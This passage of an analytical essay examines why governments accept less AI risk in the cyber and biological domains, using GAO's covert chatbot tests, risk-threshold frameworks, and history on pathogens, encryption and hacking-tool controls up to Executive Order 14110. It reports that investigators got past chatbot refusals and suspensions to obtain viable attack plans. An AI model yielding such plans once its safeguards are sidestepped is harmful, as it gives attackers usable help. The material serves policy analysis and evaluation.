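# National security and AI risk: why governments tolerate less risk in cyber and biological domains, and what that means for evaluations

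## Risk tolerance and why agencies, developers and users judge the same model differently

Since 2023, governments have treated some AI models as matters of national security. These are large general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and governments worry that one might help somebody break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Agencies now test such models, and in 2026 the US government restricted access to some of them, on evidence that their developers and many users thought too weak. Part of the reason is probably that governments have a lower risk tolerance in these two fields, meaning they accept less risk than a company or customer would. This is the usual explanation, but the phrase "risk tolerance" covers several different disagreements, and only one of them is about how much risk to accept.

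A 2026 audit shows how the parties disagree. That spring, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, covertly tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two of the chatbots about a vehicle bomb and two about an attack on the electrical grid. All four put up some resistance, such as refusals, deleted material or a suspended account, but the investigators got around it and obtained usable material from each one in under 12 hours. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, the information was not new, but the chatbots put it together in hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. Neither scenario was a cyberattack or a biological one, but the audit led to the same dispute that arises over those risks.

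GAO and Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted nearly the same facts about the test but drew different conclusions from them. GAO concluded that real attackers with the chatbots' plans "could have caused grave harm", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Anthropic asked whether the test had shown any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

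A company that uses a chatbot to write software is unlikely to consider whether a stranger could use the same product to plan a bombing, but it will notice when the chatbot refuses its requests. Some customers also say that the dangerous ability is the useful one. After the US Commerce Department placed two Anthropic models under export controls in June 2026, more than 40 people, including well-known figures in cybersecurity, signed an open letter. According to the newsletter article *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, they argued that defenders need models to find flaws in software, and that other widely available models could do much the same.

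### The terms

In this literature, risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". Tolerance therefore depends on the organisation's aims. An agency that works to prevent attacks and a firm that sells a product have different aims, so NIST expects their tolerances to vary and does not prescribe one. NIST also says that a developer and a company that deploys the developer's model can see the risk differently.

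*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats "risk tolerance" as another name for a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or company will accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) distinguishes the two, defining tolerance as the amount of risk a society or a person will withstand and a threshold as the level above which somebody has to act. The second usage is more useful here because an agency can have a tolerance that it has never written down as a threshold.

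A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model at which stronger safeguards or restrictions should apply. One example is the ability to run a cyber operation from start to finish without help. Ability is much easier to test than risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. But Koessler and colleagues point out that a company may set its threshold by asking whether a model could possibly cause great harm, without asking how likely that is, and so make the threshold too strict.

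Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than without it. It depends heavily on the person. A sample decision grid for weapons risks, NTIA's *Monitoring Template*, from the telecommunications and information agency within the US Commerce Department, grades models by the training their user would need in order to make a weapon, from a doctoral degree down to an average adult, and then by how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from an unrestricted specialist supplier, the template has the government consider restricting the models or restricting the materials. (The second option tends to drop out of the argument once everyone is looking at the model.)

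Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools, models and published information already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built their framework for judging openly released models around it, and Anthropic's question about internet searches was also about marginal risk. The idea is simple, but the baseline is hard to choose. It could be a world without AI or one that already has competitors' models. Koessler and colleagues warn that with the second baseline, each company could behave recklessly because it expects its rivals to. Marginal risk also depends on the attacker. The newsletter essay *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that Anthropic's Mythos, compared with a weaker rival model, adds a great deal of risk when an amateur uses it and probably much less when the user is a hostile state that employs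 hundreds of experts.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful tasks: trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and account monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of getting help that the safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of tasks, while a narrow one works on only a few. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or its safeguards before release.

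National security framing means treating a risk as a threat to the state, which brings in security agencies, secrecy and special legal powers. It determines who makes decisions and what tools they use, but not how much risk they should accept.

### Three disagreements under one phrase

When an agency wants to hold a model back and the developer does not, they may disagree about how likely the model is to lead to serious harm. They may instead agree on the probability but count different losses and benefits, or agree on all of these but differ in how large an expected loss they will accept. People use "lower risk tolerance" for all three cases, although strictly it describes only the last.

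The probability is where honest people can be furthest apart. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is this product with the model minus the same product without it. For an attack with several stages, P is itself a product, the chance of passing each stage given that the attacker passed the ones before. Take five stages with a 60% chance each (invented figures): the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. A model that lifts one stage to 90% raises the total to only 12%. A model that lifts all five to 90% raises it to 59%. A tester who has watched a model do one stage brilliantly can therefore be right to be impressed while a critic is right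 that little has changed, and the argument is about the other four stages.

The GAO test has this difficulty, since the agency assessed whether the information could assist planning and did not claim that an attack would succeed. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) argues that the importance of the result depends on the other defences behind a chatbot's refusals. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons but found the public evidence too thin to support any quantitative limit. They describe even their figures for cyberattacks as illustrative assumptions.

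Companies and governments also have different information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on who the malicious actors are, what they want and where society is vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues list this split as one reason AI risk is so hard to estimate. An agency and a developer could both reason correctly from what they know and still reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

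Disagreement over what to count is less obvious and perhaps more common. There is no agreed figure even for the damage cybercrime does today. Anterola and colleagues compare a worldwide estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, to the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024. The larger figure covers more countries and includes spending on defence. Two people who start from these different figures will disagree by a factor of about thirty before they consider the effect of AI.

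Benefits are no easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues found few systematic attempts. In one, maritime regulators measured an industry's benefit to society by its revenue, which would miss much of what AI might contribute to science. Developers also disagree about the value of defence. In April 2026, OpenAI was opening its cyber models to vetted offices at every level of American government while Anthropic kept Mythos inside a small consortium, and both companies said they were protecting the public. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI's head of national security policy argues that defensive help should reach more than the biggest firms.

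Risk tolerance, strictly speaking, is the willingness to bear a loss, and it varies widely across older industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British limits on the transport of dangerous substances treat a likelihood of one in a million a year as acceptable, while Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels set the figure at one in a hundred billion. These figures come from a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, and they are not strictly comparable because the activities and their benefits differ. The Dutch nuclear limit is a clearer example. It allows an accident with 10 × N deaths a probability of at most 10⁻⁵/N² a year, which is one in 100,000 for ten deaths, one in ten million for a hundred, and one in a billion for a thousand. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, so the expected number of deaths at the limit shrinks as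 the accident grows. The regulator therefore minds one large disaster more than many small accidents with the same total of deaths.

Three explanations need testing for the disputes over AI models from 2023 to 2026. The agency may have thought the harm was more likely than the developer did, counted things the developer left out, or been less willing to accept the same expected loss.

### One rule and three answers

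A simple rule shows how far one can get without any difference in tolerance. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, H the harm if things go wrong, and p the probability, added by the release, that they do. A party that cares only about expected value releases the model if

B > p × H

The two sides are equal when p = B/H, the break-even probability. Release is worthwhile only if p is below that value. The table gives three parties different figures, all of them invented.

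| Party | B | H | Break-even B/H | Expected loss at p = 1% | Choice at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $500 million | $10 billion | 5% | $100 million | Release |
| Customer | $1 million | $50 million | 2% | $0.5 million | Use it |
| State | $2 billion | $1 trillion | 0.2% | $10 billion | Hold it back |

In this example, the state, the developer and the customer agree on the probability of harm, apply the same rule and have the same attitude to risk. Only the state holds the model back, which could be mistaken for greater risk aversion. It does so because it counts a trillion dollars of harm that falls mostly on people other than the developer and its customer.

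A different estimate of p can change the decision just as easily. If the state came to believe that p was 0.1%, its expected loss would fall to $1 billion, below its benefit of $2 billion, and it would allow the release. Safeguards and limited access also reduce the expected loss. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for the manner of release, set at 1 for open sale over the internet, lower for vetted users, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download and modify. With an invented factor of 0.1 for vetted users, the state's expected loss at p = 1% drops from $10 billion to $1 billion. A limited release, the option at issue in many real disputes, is then worthwhile if vetted users account for more than half of the state's $2 billion benefit.

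Risk tolerance, in the strict sense, matters when an authority refuses to trade risk against benefit. Suppose it will not accept an added probability above 0.01% of a trillion-dollar attack, whatever the benefit. At p = 0.1%, the expected-value rule favors release by $1 billion, but this authority still refuses, and it would refuse even if the benefit rose to $50 billion. Limits of this kind are common in other fields. US aviation guidance holds that failures which would prevent a safe landing should not have a probability above one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In the usual version of such a scheme, the operator of a plant that falls between the two limits has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly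 disproportionate to the gain. In principle, benefits were considered when the limits were chosen, and they are not weighed again in each case.

With these figures, a refusal can reveal a low tolerance for risk only when the estimated risk is between 0.01% and 0.2%. Above 0.2% the state would refuse on expected value alone, and below 0.01% even the strict authority would agree. Within that range, an outside observer still cannot tell whether a refusal reflects a dislike of risk or a margin for error, because an authority that uses the ordinary rule but fears that its estimate may be twenty times too low will also stop at 0.01%. Koessler and colleagues describe such a margin of safety as a way to guard against wrongly clearing a dangerous model, with the drawback of wrongly stopping harmless ones.

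Agencies, developers and users mostly do not state how much risk they tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 0% on stating its risk tolerance as a quantity, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists how to define acceptance criteria that are meaningfully connected to harm as an unsolved problem. Most statements about an agency's tolerance are therefore inferences from what the agency did, and a refusal alone supports several different inferences.

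### Why a state might accept less

The strongest argument for caution is that the harm falls on third parties. The victims of an epidemic or a failed power grid did not buy the model and had no say in its release. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, further damage costs it nothing. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy than companies to set limits. These arguments support counting all the losses, including those the company would not bear, but they do not by themselves support tolerating less risk once all the losses are counted.

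Irreversibility at least partly justifies tolerating less risk. A developer can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that strangers have downloaded, and nobody can undo an outbreak. Delaying a release leaves the developer free to release the model later. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to widen the margin of safety as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse.

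The aviation limit concerns parts that wear out at rates engineers can learn from long records, whereas an attacker studies the defence and goes where it is weakest. Suppose a network has two ways in, each with a 30% chance of success (again an invented figure). An attacker who can try both gets in 51% of the time, since 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and a defender who closes one completely still leaves a 30% chance. The GAO investigators adapted in this way on a small scale when they tried another approach after a refusal. A success rate from a fixed set of test questions may therefore understate what a patient attacker will achieve, which is one reason a strict limit requires such a demanding evaluation. But this is a reason to raise the estimate of p, so an authority with ordinary risk tolerance should accept it too.

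Secret information can justify an agency in estimating a higher or lower risk than the developer does. The agency may know of a group looking for exactly the kind of help a model could give, or it may know that no such group exists. Outsiders hear only the decision, so they cannot tell which is true, or whether the agency had any special knowledge at all. In August 2026 the White House was keeping its framework for judging the cyber risks of new models private. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* found a fair reason for the secrecy, that knowledge of offensive abilities has strategic value, but conceded that a secret process does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate the models.

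The last reason is that officials are more likely to be blamed for an attack than for a missed benefit, which explains their caution better than it justifies it. If an official clears a model and somebody uses it in an attack, there are victims, hearings and a record of who approved it. If the official holds the model back and a hospital misses a software flaw that the model would have found, nobody connects the two. Responding to the GAO test, which she had requested, Senator Maggie Hassan said that without action by Congress a major AI-assisted attack was a matter of "when – not if", and promised an early hearing. An official who foresees such hearings has reason to be stricter than the public would want after weighing the risks and benefits.

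### What holding back costs

One objection to this caution is that delay also harms people, and in cybersecurity they are easy to identify. System owners can use the same model to find flaws that attackers would use it to find. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, a commentary from June 2026, argues that American firms and agencies had a short time to repair software before adversaries obtained comparable models, and that the restrictions were wasting it. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that a government focused on keeping models away from bad actors may neglect the dull work of making networks harder to break into.

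The same rule can account for defenders' use of the model. With the state's figures, attackers' use of the model adds 1 percentage point to the probability of a trillion-dollar attack. If defenders' use lowers the probability of an equally costly attack by 0.9 percentage points, the net increase is 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the state should release the model. If defenders' use lowers the probability by more than 1 percentage point, release reduces the overall risk, and the state that fears an attack most has the strongest reason to release. An authority that applies its limit only to harm from releasing a model, and never to harm from withholding it, is not minimising the risk of an attack.

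The strength of the objection depends on the field and on how quickly defenders act. In cybersecurity, defenders gain only if they find and install fixes before attackers exploit the same flaws, and many organisations are slow to do so. In biology, attackers and defenders are less evenly matched because a vaccine takes much longer to reach people than a software update does, so an attacker may hold the advantage for a long time. The case for a strict limit is therefore stronger for biological help than for cyber help, although agencies often treat the two together.

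A national security framing can also lead governments to accept more risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the idea of an arms race with China has served to justify weaker safety standards for military AI than older defence systems had to meet. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that the upper limit for risk from nuclear power should be near the risks people accept in routine living, about one death a year per 10,000 people, with a design target 10,000 times lower. He held that in a democracy experts should measure the risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West direct this argument at AI companies, but it applies equally to a security agency that sets its limit in private. If they are right about military use, the same government can tolerate much less risk from a stranger's use of a model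 than from its own forces' use of one.

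## Before AI models: security rules for pathogens, encryption and hacking tools

Governments restricted dangerous biology and some kinds of software long before large AI models existed. Officials limited access to material with ordinary uses because a few people might misuse it, and scientists and companies objected that the restrictions did more harm than good. The restrictions in biology mostly stayed in place despite the objections, but the US government backed down more than once on cybersecurity, partly because defenders needed the same tools as attackers.

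### Pathogens and the anthrax letters

In the mid-1990s a former member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, illegally obtained plague bacteria by mail order. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's history *Bioterrorism*, Congress responded in 1996 with a law regulating transfers of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Within weeks the Patriot Act limited who could access select agents, and a 2002 law extended the rules to possession and use.

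The US health secretary decides which human pathogens go on the list. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the secretary to consider a pathogen's effect on health, how contagious it is, whether treatments and vaccines exist, and other criteria such as the needs of vulnerable groups. The first three concern how bad an outbreak would be, so the secretary can list a pathogen without estimating how likely anyone is to misuse it. This suggests a low risk tolerance, although the law doesn't state one.

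The likelihood of misuse became a factor later, in 2010, when President Obama ordered the departments to designate a "Tier 1" of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the greatest potential for mass casualties or similar devastation. The order also warned that costly and complicated rules could discourage legitimate research, and asked the departments to consider shortening the list. A 2012 rule created the tier, set stricter security for it, and cut the number of listed agents.

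The Justice Department closed the anthrax case in 2010 after concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. If that is right, the attacker already had lawful access to anthrax, and a rule that only kept unauthorised people out would not have stopped him. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It also found no sound basis for estimating what skills the attacker had needed, or whether the preparation had taken days or months. Measuring uplift requires knowing how hard a task is without help, and that remained unknown for this attack even after the FBI had spent 600,000 working hours on the case.

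### The bird flu papers

The next dispute was about whether to publish research details. In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might become able to spread between mammals. One came from Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the members argued for more than five weeks, in hundreds of emails and over 24 hours of conference calls. In November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that could help somebody misuse the work.

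The board had no legal power over the journals, and the government had no system for passing the missing details to researchers who needed them. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported at the time that the editors of *Nature* and *Science* were waiting to decide until they knew how such a system would work. Without one, the journals were largely limited to publishing the details for everyone or withholding them even from researchers who needed them.

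In March 2012 the board met again, with revised papers, unpublished data on the disease and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after further revision. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board favoured unrestricted publication unless somebody could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk, or unless the risks were so great that "no amount of potential benefits can justify" them. The second condition gives no number, but official bodies rarely put such a low tolerance for risk in writing.

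The 12 members in the majority and the 6 in the minority were given the same test. Judging by their written reasons, they disagreed about the probability of harm and the size of the benefit. The majority thought that Fouchier's revised paper would not enable misuse in the near term and that its data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought that the paper would directly enable misuse and that existing surveillance systems could not make much use of the data soon.

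Scientists also disputed how bad a pandemic would be. H5N1 had killed 340 of 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, or 59%. As *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts, the virologist Peter Palese thought this rate was too high because it left out people with mild infections or no symptoms, while others defended a range of 30% to 80%.

The board attributed its change of mind to the new information, and nothing in its report suggests that members had decided to accept more risk. But it was also under outside pressure, since the World Health Organization had already advised full publication and the board worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding useful health information. The government accepted the board's new advice in April.

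The affair also revived a stalled policy. In 2007 the NSABB had proposed oversight of "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results others could directly misuse. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes the policy that followed in March 2012. It required federal agencies to look closely at proposals that involved both at least one of 15 pathogens and toxins and at least one of seven worrying experimental effects. Agencies weighed the risks against the benefits and could refuse funding.

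In 2013, a stricter framework for H5N1 research set seven mandatory conditions and required a review at a level above the agency that wanted to fund the work. Epstein considers the most important condition to be that the virus could also arise in nature. If it could not, the research would create the danger it was supposed to guard against.

After accidents at government laboratories in 2014, the White House paused funding for some research on influenza and two coronaviruses. The health department ended its pause in December 2017 with rules that applied to any project "reasonably anticipated" to create a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Some researchers objected that nobody can know the result of an experiment in advance. Epstein replies that a rule which waits for the result can't prevent anything. (The same difficulty arises with capability thresholds for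 models that nobody has trained yet.)

Although the standard was strict, only four proposals went through this review in the following seven years. Yet in one survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might qualify. According to Epstein, either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research escaped the rules. None of these policies covered privately funded work.

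### Encryption and intrusion software

Until 1996, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, on the same export list as weapons. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it had an interest in stopping good encryption from spreading. Foreigners could cause the feared loss of intelligence just by using the software as intended, without attacking anything.

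American companies could generally export encryption products only if their keys were short, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used spare time on academic computers to find the key to one message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. American customers could have 128-bit keys, and searching through all of those would take 2⁸⁸ times as long as searching through all the 40-bit keys.

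The case for the controls weakened over several years. Foreign firms sold strong encryption, and free programs such as Phil Zimmermann's PGP had been spreading over the internet since 1991, so each additional American export added less risk. Meanwhile, banks and online shops needed the protection. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee concluded that wider use of encryption would on balance do more good than harm. Although most of its members had security clearances, the committee held that the public could debate the policy reasonably without secret information.

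President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export list later that year. From January 2000, companies could sell retail encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a technical review. Some requirements remained, and they still applied to many security products when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the department's export office, drafted its rule on hacking tools.

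The weak encryption outlasted the policy. In 2015, fifteen years after companies had stopped needing export-grade keys, researchers described an attack called FREAK, in which an eavesdropper tricked some browsers and websites, including ones Americans used, into using those keys.

The controls on hacking tools began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 states on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. In 2013 its members added an entry on "intrusion software", roughly meaning a program that gets past a computer's defences to take or alter data or to run somebody else's instructions. According to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, the entry covered products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the software itself, and was meant to make tools for cyberattacks and surveillance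 harder to acquire.

Wassenaar's lists have no legal force in the United States, so the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its own rule in May 2015. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* describes one worry among security researchers, that they might find a flaw in a foreign company's product and be unable to report it immediately. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that researchers prove a flaw is real with "the very same tools" that others use to build attacks for sale. Bratus (2015), an academic security researcher, told the bureau that its wording was too broad and vague, and that its later clarifications fixed neither problem. Cisco, Google and Symantec also objected, and the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal in late July, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*.

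Congress then pressed the administration to reopen the international text. In March 2016 the commerce secretary announced in a public letter that the United States had proposed eliminating some of the controls. Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware* calls the public letter an unusual step. In December 2017 the other members instead kept the entry but exempted exchanges for reporting flaws and responding to incidents. The United States adopted its own version in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement, with a licence exception for many ordinary exports.

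The amendment made the rules depend less on what the technology could do and more on why someone was sending it. This was probably unavoidable, because any description of an attack tool also fits the tool a defender uses to check whether a repair has worked. A list of 15 pathogens and toxins, by contrast, does not affect most biologists.

### Flaws that the government keeps

American agencies also use hacking tools. When an agency finds a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, it can tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. If it keeps the secret, somebody else may find the flaw or steal the tool that uses it. The NSA had known of one such flaw in Microsoft Windows. After an unknown group leaked the agency's attack tools, criminals and foreign states used the flaw too, and in May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked computers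 around the world, including some in British hospitals.

That November the government published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under which agencies make this choice together. The NSA runs the secretariat, and the review board includes intelligence agencies, agencies that protect networks, and the State and Commerce departments. According to CIO Dive, they weigh four sets of interests: defensive, commercial, international, and a combined set for intelligence, law enforcement and operations. The criteria include the flaw's severity and how many people it could affect. If the agencies keep a flaw secret, they have to revisit that decision after a year, according to The Washington Times (2017).

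The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an official who said, "We have given up some really exquisite capabilities." Outsiders have little way to check that claim because they seldom see the individual decisions.

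The process amounts to a stated policy of accepting some cyber risk. An agency that keeps a software flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed, including Americans, because it values the intelligence more than their protection. Biology has no equivalent policy. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and an international convention has banned them since 1975, so the government can refuse someone a pathogen without giving up a weapon of its own. When a security agency restricts a hacking tool, it may have a low tolerance for risk, but it may also want to keep the advantage for itself.

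Cyber incidents happen constantly, so officials and insurers have data on them, and most victims recover. After the NotPetya attack of June 2017, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, according to its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe. Deaths from an epidemic can't be undone. But some cyber harm is permanent too, because stolen secrets stay stolen and an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people. Everyday incidents are therefore a poor guide to the rare attacks that security agencies fear most. In those cases, cyber and biological risks are more alike than the averages suggest.

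### Existential threats and exceptional measures

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how some dangers end up with security agencies, a process they call securitisation. Somebody with authority presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and argues that it calls for measures outside normal politics. If the audience accepts this argument, the measures become possible. An attempt that the audience doesn't accept is only a "securitising move". They set aside whether the threat is real, and generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics.

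The theory fits the anthrax laws fairly well. Congress passed two new laws on laboratories within months of the attacks (Brickley, *New Antiterrorism Tenets Trouble Scientists*). The theory also fits the 2015 rule on hacking tools, as a failed attempt. Industry and Congress did not accept the argument, and an ordinary public consultation was enough to stop the rule. The theory can't be used to judge whether the officials were right, because the same steps can occur whether a threat is real or imagined.

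Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, also object to describing terrorism as an existential threat. In 2008, Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff called the struggle against terrorism a "significant existential" one. Mueller and Stewart argue that once people accept such language, they can't evaluate the problem sensibly, because no cost looks too high if survival is at stake.

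The journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* describes a related idea. Suskind reports that in November 2001, after a briefing on contacts between Pakistani nuclear scientists and al-Qaeda, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty.

Mueller and Stewart put the possible loss from a nuclear explosion in a crowded city at up to $5 trillion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $50 billion, which already justifies a great deal of effort, but treating the attack as certain raises the figure to $5 trillion. Someone who follows the doctrine ignores the probability, so this is not strictly a low risk tolerance. The doctrine also fails when the response carries a 1% chance of some other disaster, such as an unnecessary war, because that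 disaster would then count as certain too. Mueller and Stewart quote the security writer Bruce Schneier, who makes a similar point that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite.

### Counting the attacks

Mueller and Stewart wanted to know whether the extra money that the United States spent on homeland security after 2001 was worth it. They turned the break-even rule around and asked how many attacks a year the spending would have to face in order to pay for itself:

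attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

They put the extra cost at $75 billion a year and assumed, generously in their view, that it removed 45% of the risk. They set the loss per attack at $100 million, a high estimate for a small attack such as the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010. To break even, the spending would have to face about 1,667 attacks a year ($75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45)), or more than four a day, all of which would have succeeded without it. They argue that even if every plot exposed since 2001 had succeeded, the damage would have been far smaller than that. For the $5 trillion nuclear attack, the break-even rate is one every 30 years.

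The usual objection is that this kind of arithmetic fails for rare catastrophes, because it multiplies an enormous loss by a tiny probability that nobody knows. Mueller and Stewart answer that the method is sound and the problem is how people use the result. The objection still has some force. If terrorists would otherwise set off a nuclear weapon once every 30 years on average, a decade without one would still occur about 71% of the time, since (29/30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.71. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 90 years without a nuclear attack. The ten years after 2001 were long enough to show that car bombs did not justify the spending, but too short to show whether the risk of nuclear terrorism did.

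Mueller and Stewart's second, stronger answer is that somebody who fears a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing nuclear attacks, not on general protection. They later applied similar reasoning to aviation. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* examines a plan to fit second barriers to cockpit doors for $13.5 million a year, to double the budget for training and arming pilots, and to cut spending on air marshals by 75%, to $300 million. Uncertainty about a catastrophe can justify inexpensive measures to prevent it without justifying expensive general protection.

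Most cyberattacks, like the car bombs, are common enough to count. An engineered epidemic is closer to the nuclear case, and a severe attack on a power grid probably falls in between.

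## 2023 to 2025: AI model testing becomes a national security task

The older security rules relied on lists of pathogens, encryption key lengths and types of hacking tool. A general-purpose AI model doesn't fit on such a list, because the same model may draft letters, explain chemistry and find software flaws. Between 2023 and 2025, American, British and European officials tried several ways to define which models were dangerous and who should check them. They wrote a great deal about testing but very little about how much risk they would accept.

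### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), a "dual-use foundation model" must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), be trained on broad data and be useful in many contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception.

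A model meets this definition even if its developer has added safeguards. Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) explained that this is because somebody who has the model can train away its refusals for a few hundred dollars, while training the model in the first place can cost tens of millions.

The order attached fairly mild duties to this strict definition of danger. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they protected the model from theft, and how it did in red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Until NIST wrote guidance, they also had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. The reporting rules gave Commerce no power to stop a release. Their legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in support of national defence.

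Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the order used computing power as an interim measure. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days, and the biological one in 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes. (Real training runs use only part of the theoretical capacity.)

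The thousandfold difference looks like a lower tolerance for biological risk. It could also be a technical adjustment, since a model trained only on biological sequences probably needs much less computing power to become good at designing them than a chatbot that also has to learn everything else. It is unclear from the numbers alone which reason mattered more.

Size is also a poor guide to ability. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition. Some biological design tools have only a few hundred million parameters.

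President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Commerce had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

### The institutes and Memorandum 25

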